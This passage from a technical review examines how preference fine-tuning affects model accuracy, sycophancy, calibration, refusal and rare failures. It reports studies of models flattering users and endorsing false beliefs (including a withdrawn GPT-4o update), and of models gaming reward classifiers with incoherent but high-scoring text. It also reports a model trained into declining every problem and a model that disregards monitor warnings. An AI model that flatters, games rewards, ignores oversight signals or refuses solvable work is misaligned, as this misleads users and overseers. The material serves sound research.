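where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the answers. If agreeing answers score half a $\beta$ higher than corrections, a model that agreed 20 per cent of the time will agree 29 per cent of the time. A model that agreed 1 per cent of the time will rise only to 1.6 per cent. Training therefore does most harm on questions where the model already wavers.

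Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make $m_1$ larger than $m_0$ even when corrections score higher on average. In that case, agreement can fall under light training and rise under heavier training.

Whether a reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones on average depends on how strongly raters favour each, as well as how often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two average scores equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is plainly dangerous. They choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.1, so the reward model scores correcting answers slightly higher on average.

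Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score answers that endorse a user's mistake higher than answers that correct it. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to a right answer, such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The endorsements scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

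Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all prompts would hide the ones where endorsements scored higher. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-n to an SFT model, increasing n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is the most likely to believe any mistakes in the prompt. They did not test this. Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons both collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

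Those buttons contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

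The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later said this was "the wrong call". The case shows that users can approve of worse behaviour, but OpenAI did not publish error rates for the two versions, so it is unclear how much accuracy suffered.

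### The cost of a warmer style

Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy after changing only the style of a model's training answers. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

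The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions. It grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

Fine-tuning itself is unlikely to have caused the extra errors. As a control, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. Warm answers were also shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length.

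The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The experiment shows that style and accuracy are linked inside a model, but it does not show that preference fine-tuning makes models less accurate, because all of this training was SFT. If raters prefer warm answers, training on their choices could raise the error rate even when no rater chooses a false answer over a true one. Li and colleagues found a related side effect of SFT on preferred answers. The share of stereotyped statements about social groups that their models agreed with rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent, and SFT caused most of the change.

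### Rewarding accuracy directly

Wen and colleagues tested whether the imperfect rewards explained why correctness had not improved. They trained the same models again, rewarding only correct choices in the reading task and only programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, so a fault in their PPO training had not caused the earlier failure. Raters also accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than they did after training on the imperfect rewards.

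But approval rose only slightly, and it fell in one task, so a developer who chose models by their ratings could have rejected the more accurate one. In the reading task, the model was rewarded for its choice but not for its argument, and the arguments were so unconvincing that raters often said they were unsure. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

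Rewarding a model for accuracy requires a source of correct answers. For the reading task, three to five people worked on each question without a time limit to produce the answer key, and each programming problem needed dozens of tests. Checking answers this way is feasible for mathematics, code and some factual questions, but much harder for advice or a long report. OpenAI says it combines several rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update shows that the relative weights of these rewards greatly affect a model's answers.

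Where no answer key exists, a developer can still correct for a known bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops ideal RLHF from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

or zero if $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$. In the earlier example, in which agreeing answers scored half a $\beta$ higher, the penalty is half a $\beta$ and the model goes on agreeing 20 per cent of the time. Among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the one this produces is the closest to the ordinary RLHF model in KL divergence, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

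Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The penalty requires a program that detects when the user is mistaken and when an answer endorses the mistake. Users often only hint at their beliefs, and training may produce answers that please the user but that the program fails to flag.

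Detecting hidden errors in general is even harder. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs written by a model that researchers had trained to produce them on cue, but the probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model's wrong programs.

Another approach is to help the raters, for example by giving them a model's critique of each answer or having two models argue opposite sides. According to Wen and colleagues, most studies of such aids have not tested them on errors that are hard to see, and raters need the most help with those.

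## Does the model still signal when it may be wrong?

An error does less harm when the model signals that it may be wrong, because the user can then check the answer or ignore it. A careful nurse will look up a drug dose if the model rates it only 40 per cent likely to be right, but the same wrong dose stated with confidence may reach the patient. The harm from a model's worst outputs therefore depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and on whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information.

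### Equal accuracy, different confidence

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

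$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose two models, C and D, each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Confidence (per cent) | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| D | 90 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

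Model C has a calibration error of zero, and Model D's is 0.2. A user who checks every answer with less than 50 per cent confidence will check 40 of Model C's answers and catch 24 of its 30 errors. The same user will check none of Model D's answers and miss all 30 errors.

A model can have low calibration error without signalling which of its answers may be wrong. If a model was right 70 per cent of the time and gave every answer 70 per cent confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

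Real models can differ as much as C and D. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. It found that 93 per cent of GPT-4's answers were right when the model gave them an average probability of 96 per cent. Only 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers were right at a similar probability.

The result also depends on how confidence is defined. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the letter A a probability of 10 per cent, the other letters 2 per cent between them, and the rest to opening words such as "The". Its confidence in A is 10 per cent by one common definition and 83 per cent by another, which counts only the letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in one case lowered it from 0.891 to 0.066. Fine-tuning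 changes how answers begin, so a careless researcher could mistake a change of style for a change in calibration.

### How fine-tuning distorts a model's probabilities

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that fine-tuning made GPT-4's calibration worse. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the four options closely matched how often each was right, but the match was much worse after fine-tuning. However, GPT-4 became much better at rejecting common misconceptions on TruthfulQA after RLHF, although OpenAI had not checked whether the training data contained questions from that test.

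GPT-4's fine-tuning had several parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer by comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

The paper attributes this to the training objectives. Pretraining and SFT use a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and DPO does not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument for why pretraining produces this match. If a model's probabilities were consistently too high for some group of answers, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should already have learned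 it.

RLHF can break the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy even when its reward is correct. Suppose that on each of a large set of two-option questions, a model gives one option a probability of 70 per cent, and that option is right 70 per cent of the time. The model is calibrated, but because it samples its answers, it picks the less likely option 30 per cent of the time and is right on only 58 per cent of questions.

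Suppose a right answer earns $5\beta$ more reward than a wrong one, and the model cannot tell when the less likely option is right. The likelier option earns $2\beta$ more on average, so ideal training raises its probability to about 95 per cent. Accuracy rises to 68 per cent, but the probability now greatly overstates how often that option is right. Accuracy improves and calibration worsens for the same reason: the model now rarely samples the less likely option, which was usually wrong.

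Some of the lost information is recoverable. In the same example, training would raise a probability of 60 per cent to about 80, so the probabilities stay in the same order and someone who has the pretrained model can undo the distortion. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model to correct the confidence of fine-tuned ones. This cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with SFT and DPO, it cut the error on medical questions from 25.2 to 5.4 per cent.

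### Confidence in words

Most users never see token probabilities, so they have to rely on what the model writes. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small fine-tuned models how confident they were in their answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models were right 16 to 29 per cent of the time, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by their token probabilities. On easier tests, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than the token probabilities. All five models had been fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused the overconfidence.

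*Resisting Correction* (Cataneo, 2026) compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 500 school maths problems. After each answer, each version received a hint, presented as coming from an outside monitor, about how much confidence the answer deserved. It then stated its own confidence. The table shows the average response to hints that confidence should be low.

| Way of asking | Pretrained: hint | Pretrained: response | Fine-tuned: hint | Fine-tuned: response |
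|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to report the hinted figure | 27 | 27 | 25 | 25 |
| Explain the figure, then report it | 27 | 27 | 25 | 42 |
| Choose the lower of two values | 27 | 90 | 25 | 25 |
| "How confident are you?" | – | – | 25 | 65 |

The fine-tuned model could repeat a low figure when told to, but in ordinary conversation its stated confidence was almost unrelated to the hint. A chart in the paper shows that the pretrained model followed hints in conversation too, though the results table omits that case. When asked to choose the lower value, the pretrained model failed and the fine-tuned model did so perfectly, so fine-tuning did not make the model less responsive on every task.

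Following a hint is also different from being calibrated. Each answer received low, medium and high hints whether or not it was right, so a model that always copied them would have been badly calibrated. But Cataneo reports that calibration error fell from 0.65 to 0.28 after fine-tuning. The experiment shows a risk for systems that pass warnings to a model in plain text and expect it to relay them, but it covers one small model and does not separate the effects of preference fine-tuning from those of SFT.

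### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested how often 32 models did this, drawn from OpenAI's GPT family (up to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA family and BigScience's open BLOOM family. It compared "raw" pretrained models with "shaped-up" ones, which had gone through some kind of fine-tuning.

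The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer science questions and rearrange information such as a conference agenda. Each kind of task came in 15 wordings. Zhou and colleagues rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. They classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, counting refusals, evasions and any text that did not answer the question as avoidant.

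The shaped-up models gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to wording. They also gave more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. They were not much more likely to say "I don't know" to a hard question than to an easy one. They also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

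Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a raw model answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $L$ points, the models score $20 - 20L$ and $60 - 35L$. The successor scores higher only if $L$ is below about 2.7, so it is clearly better for a pub quiz but probably not for drug doses.

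The study's title is stronger than its evidence about caution. Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that could not pass for an answer, such as an irrelevant continuation. Nobody would act on such text, so it does little harm, but it doesn't show that the model had detected a gap in its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that when the shaped-up models still avoided a question, they more often did so usefully, by admitting a lack of knowledge.

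The results are also weak evidence about preference fine-tuning in particular. The shaped-up BLOOM models and some of the GPT models had learned from examples of many tasks, with no human preferences. Llama 2's chat models had gone through RLHF, but the study compared them with the pretrained models, so the difference includes the effect of SFT. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the people who rated difficulty were not experts, and that the study left out models that use tools or reason at length.

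The models are also old now. In a supplementary document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the failures still occurred in late 2024, but not how common they were.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, which it would certainly miss by saying "I don't know". If developers choose training methods by their scores on such tests, they will favour models that guess.

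Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly false answer.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

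$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points.

A similar calculation applies to preference fine-tuning. Suppose raters value "I don't know" at a share $t$ of a right answer and an error they notice at zero, but miss a share $m$ of errors and score those as right. An attempt then earns $p + (1-p)m$ on average, so guessing pays whenever

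$$p > \frac{t-m}{1-m}$$

Suppose "I don't know" earns half the reward of a right answer. If raters catch every error, the model maximises its reward by answering only when it is more than 50 per cent sure. If they miss 40 per cent of errors, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent, and if they miss half or more, any guess with some chance of being right scores better than "I don't know". In Wen and colleagues' reading test, raters accepted up to 70 per cent of the trained model's wrong answers.

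Kalai and colleagues also show why models do some guessing even before fine-tuning. A pretrained model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Answering "I don't know" would avoid these errors but move the model's probabilities away from those of its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had noted that developers were reducing false statements after pretraining at some cost to calibration. A loss of calibration in token probabilities can therefore be a sign that a model has learned to decline to answer.

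### How often current models guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds an experiment. In February 2026 the team put the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to four leading models. They then repeated the test with a safeguard: the model answered each question twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

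| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points. All four models would score lower with the safeguard on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

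Accuracy can be misleading, as a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows. On the same questions, o4-mini was right 20.6 per cent of the time and wrong 76.8 per cent, while GPT-5-mini was right 16.0 per cent, wrong 20.8 per cent, and declined the rest. When both models were instructed to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often (21.8 against 20.2 per cent). It could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining.

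The four leading models declined more often when told how the test scored errors, but still not often enough. With a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. The paper concedes that real users rarely state such a penalty, so the model has to judge how much an error would matter.

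Models also vary widely in how well they spot a question that has no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of bacteria and told them to answer "NA" if they did not know the species. The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 92 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 made up 2.5 per cent of its answers, far below its 44 per cent error rate on SimpleQA. An invented name is probably easier to recognise than a gap in knowledge of a real subject, and here the prompt allowed models to decline.

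### Training a model to express doubt or stop

Developers can directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. One such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it. A wrong answer receives a reward of −0.90 at 95 per cent confidence but only −0.01 at 10 per cent.

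Another approach is to train the model to stop when it is likely to fail. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for an error and $c$ for a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know" or undoing changes to a database. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if its chance of success exceeds $c$, as under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule.

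With this reward, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms soon trained a model in a maze task to always go to a safe square near the start. One of them also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to decline every maths problem in its training set. Once a model almost always chooses the safe option or declines, it rarely produces a successful attempt, so training does almost nothing to make it try more often.

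Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the model's probabilities of success and error on a problem. Because of the logarithm, raising the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent adds about 20 times as much to the first term as raising it from 50 to 51, so the model keeps an incentive to attempt problems it seldom solves.

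The new objective also changes how often the ideal model attempts a problem. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem succeed with probability $p$, and the model can choose only how often to try. If $p$ is at least $c$, it should always try. Otherwise the objective is highest when it tries a share $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time, which keeps its error rate on that problem at $1-c$. With $c = 0.8$ and a 50 per cent chance of success, it should try 40 per cent of the time, whereas under the simple reward it should never try. GracefulRL therefore protects less against errors than the simple reward does, in order to keep the model solving problems.

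The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at five levels of caution, which the user selects with a phrase in the prompt. On AIME competition problems, moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. But the cautious model declined at least 73 per cent of the problems. It was right on at most 17.8 per cent of all problems, so at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. Across most success rates, GracefulRL also made fewer errors than a version of RLCR that declines when its confidence falls below a cut-off.

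In a version of Minesweeper, caution had no such drawback. A model trained with $c = 0.5$ won 77.4 per cent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 per cent, while a model trained only to win won 67.4 per cent and hit a mine in 17.0 per cent. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safe kept the model in positions where it could still win. The model trained only to win made most of its errors late in the game, when a reckless move was its best remaining chance of a reward.

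The caution the model learned on maths carried over to unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine. On a benchmark of such questions, its score for declining at the right times rose from 0.47 at a low caution setting to 0.68 at the highest. Qwen's own fine-tuned model of the same size scored 0.59.

All of these experiments used small models and tasks whose answers could be checked automatically. Preference fine-tuning would produce the same result only if raters noticed when an answer was wrong and preferred "I don't know" to it.

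## Do rare and severe failures shrink too, and can training target them?

Ordinary preference fine-tuning makes severe failures less common, but its effect on a failure weakens as that failure becomes rarer. Newer methods that train directly on bad outputs can reduce failures further, but researchers have tested them mostly on small models, and on failures far more common than one in a million.

Rare failures matter at scale, because a model that fails once in a million queries fails a thousand times in a billion. Neither the average nor the 5 per cent quantile would show whether training had removed these failures.

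### Why ordinary RLHF stalls

Reinforcement learning directly suppresses a bad output only when the model samples it. Otherwise the output can become rarer only as a side effect of other changes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that as training makes bad outputs rarer, there are fewer chances to correct them. With 500 outputs in each batch, a one-in-a-million failure turns up in about one batch in 2,000.

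A simple case shows how sharply progress slows. Suppose a model has one kind of failure, with probability $p$, which earns $\Delta$ less reward than any other output. If each training step follows the average gradient with step size $\eta$, the failure rate changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of steps. One factor of $p$ arises because the model samples the failure only that often, and the other because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability less. Cutting the failure rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent therefore takes nearly ten times as many steps as cutting it from 10 to 1 per cent, and the next tenfold cut takes ten times as many again.

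The KL penalty also limits how far RLHF can reduce failures, however long training runs. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 outputs and scores $2\beta$ below the rest, ideal RLHF still leaves about one failure in 7,400. Zhao and colleagues note that any model with a lower failure rate than the optimum must do worse on the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the penalty. Once training is nearly complete, a method that targets rare failures will therefore lower this objective, and the aim is to keep the decrease small.

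DPO has a related weakness. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it may not learn to avoid failures that are missing or rare in that set.

### Training a second model to find bad outputs

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad outputs that the main model might still produce. The search model aims for the distribution

$$q^*(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-b\,r(y)}$$

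where $\pi$ is the main model as it currently stands, $r$ is the reward and $b$ sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. This is the ideal RLHF formula with the reward's sign reversed and the current model in place of the reference model. Suppose the main model writes an output with a reward of −5 once in 1,000 tries and otherwise earns 5. With $b = 1$, the bad output makes up 96 per cent of the search model's target.

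At each step, the search model writes a batch of outputs and the reward model scores them. Training then lowers the main model's probability of producing these outputs, giving more weight to those that are more probable under the target distribution. Training also applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the main model's outputs to keep the average reward high. Because the target distribution depends on the current main model, the search moves on to other failures once the main model stops producing a particular one.

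In the simple case above, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take about the same number of steps with the extra term, as long as the search model kept finding the failure.

An earlier version of the method used ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad outputs too, comparing each one's score with their average. If three outputs score −8, −6 and −4, the last is above average, so training makes it more likely. As a result, the main model quickly learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst. The final version lowers the probability of all the bad outputs.

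Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on a task small enough for them to calculate the failure rate exactly. A small model, DistilGPT2, continued the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output was bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm cut the probability of bad outputs quickly at first, but then made little progress. RePULSe kept lowering that probability and finished at a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

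This version had no KL penalty, and by the end the main model was writing phrases such as "member member", which the classifier scored highly, so the equal rewards do not show that the outputs were equally good. With a strong KL penalty, the outputs were sensible and varied, and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning with extra penalties for low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

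Two larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model writing up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some written to provoke harmful answers. In the first test, rewards ranged from about −7 to 7, and an output counted as bad if its reward fell below −5. In the second, rewards ranged from about −10 to 10, and the threshold was −7. The team chose these thresholds by reading outputs, so that most outputs below the threshold were egregiously bad.

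RePULSe needs samples from two models, so the team gave the other methods twice as many updates to the main model to equalise the number of samples. Even so, RePULSe had a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs, most clearly where bad outputs were already rare. Reweighting the main model's own samples, without a search model, worked less well.

These tests could not detect one-in-a-million failures. The first drew 50,000 outputs from each trained model and the second drew 10,000. Even if the outputs were independent, finding no bad ones would only rule out failure rates above 0.006 per cent in the first test and 0.03 per cent in the second. Both tests also used the reward model's scores to identify bad outputs, so they missed any harmful output that scored well. RePULSe's search did not target such outputs either.

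The advantage also depended on how fully the models had been trained. With a weaker KL penalty, training took longer to converge, and the other methods were far ahead because they had made more updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to catch up with enough computation, but they could not test this. They also warn that the search model may have little to learn from if the main model already fails very rarely. The search model is trained to produce harmful text, so a capable one would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

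### Training on the worst share of outputs

Another approach is to train for CVaR, the average over the worst share of outputs, instead of the average over all outputs. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate a batch of outputs, rank them by reward minus the KL penalty, and update the model only on the lowest.

A model that trains only on failures from the start may never learn what a good output looks like. The method therefore starts with a model that has already had SFT on good examples, and gradually limits training to the worst outputs. On a film-review task, training lasted 194 rounds with 128 outputs in each. The first 30 rounds used every output. The share used then fell steadily to the worst 40 per cent, where it stayed for about the last ten rounds. On a task about toxic Wikipedia comments, the final share was 20 per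 cent.

In the film-review task, the model had to continue a review so that it sounded positive. In two other tasks, it had to continue Wikipedia discussion comments or web text without being toxic. The next table gives the average score on hard prompts, which are those whose own text scored below a cut-off for sentiment or toxicity. The scores are raw classifier outputs, and higher is better.

| Training of GPT-2 | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text |
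|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| SFT | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| SFT, then RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| SFT, then risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

The risk-averse version did best on all three tasks. The evidence is weaker for film reviews because results varied a lot among the three training runs of each method, and the gap is only about twice its standard error. Chaudhary and colleagues ranked all the prompts by how negative or toxic they were. In their charts, the risk-averse model does better than the RLHF model overall and does especially well on the riskiest prompts.

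For web text, they also report average scores over all prompts, from a single run. Compared with SFT, ordinary RLHF raised the overall average by 1.14 points and the hard-prompt average by 1.23, so it helped hard prompts only slightly more than the rest. Risk-averse RLHF added another 0.29 points overall and 0.39 on hard prompts.

The rise in the overall average is odd, since ordinary RLHF aims at the average and the risk-averse version does not. Ordinary RLHF may not have finished improving, or the risk-averse model may have moved further from the reference model because the method adjusted the KL penalty using only the worst outputs. Comparing the two models at the same KL divergence would help settle this.

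But perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed piece of human text, was 4 to 7 per cent higher after risk-averse RLHF than after ordinary RLHF. Focusing on a smaller share of the worst outputs raised both reward and perplexity. On film reviews, moving from the worst 40 per cent to the worst 20 per cent raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

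Higher scores did not always mean better writing. One prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". In the risk-averse model's continuation, the reviewer called the acting fantastic and said they would watch the film over and over. This contradicted the start of the review, but the classifier scored it higher than the RLHF model's less cheerful continuation.

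The method also works mainly on hard prompts. It ranks outputs to many different prompts together, so the worst 40 per cent come largely from prompts that are already negative or toxic, and few are occasional failures on easy prompts.

### A model with adjustable caution

Liu and colleagues, who calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, train one model that can adopt different levels of caution. During training they vary the share $\alpha$ of outputs that counts as the worst, from 10 to 90 per cent, and feed its value into the model. They use a formula that gives CVaR without having to sort the outputs:

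$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Here $G$ is an output's reward minus the KL penalty and $\eta$ is a threshold. If ten outputs score 1 to 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the formula reaches its maximum at $\eta = 2$, where it equals $2 - 5 \times 0.1 = 1.5$, the average of the two worst scores. A small extra network learns to predict the threshold for each prompt.

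For comparison, they trained separate models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each for a fixed $\alpha$. They drew 64 outputs per test prompt and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring share. The next table gives results for film reviews, where the score is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment.

| Model | Average of worst 20 per cent | Average of worst 80 per cent |
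|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained for the worst 10 per cent | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for the worst 90 per cent | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable, set to the share tested | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training to improve the worst 10 per cent rather than the worst 90 per cent improved the lower tail by 0.37 but worsened results over the broader range by 0.10. More surprisingly, training to improve the worst 90 per cent, which is close to ordinary RLHF, left the lower tail worse than before fine-tuning.

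The size of these effects is doubtful because the published scores are inconsistent. The model trained to improve its worst 90 per cent of outputs has published averages of 0.69 over the worst 60 per cent and 0.89 over the worst 80 per cent. No output can score above 1, so if the first average is right, the second could be at most 0.77.

The trade-off did not appear in a test of harmfulness. The model trained for the worst 10 per cent of outputs scored higher than the model trained for the worst 90 per cent, both on the worst 20 per cent of outputs (8.48 against 5.57) and on the worst 80 per cent (9.14 against 8.74). Experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results.

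The adjustable model performs almost as well as separate models, each trained for one level, but its user still has to choose the level. Liu and colleagues know of no accepted way to do this. They also warn that someone could deliberately choose a less cautious level, and suggest that developers limit the available levels in sensitive uses.

None of these experiments trained on a smaller share of outputs than the worst 10 per cent. Extending the approach to the worst one in a million would take about a million samples for each useful example, a problem that RePULSe's search model is meant to solve.

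### Guarding against unfamiliar prompts

A model can also fail because users ask for things that were rare in its training data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train for the least favourable mix of prompts within a certain distance of the training mix:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{D:\;d(D,\,D_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

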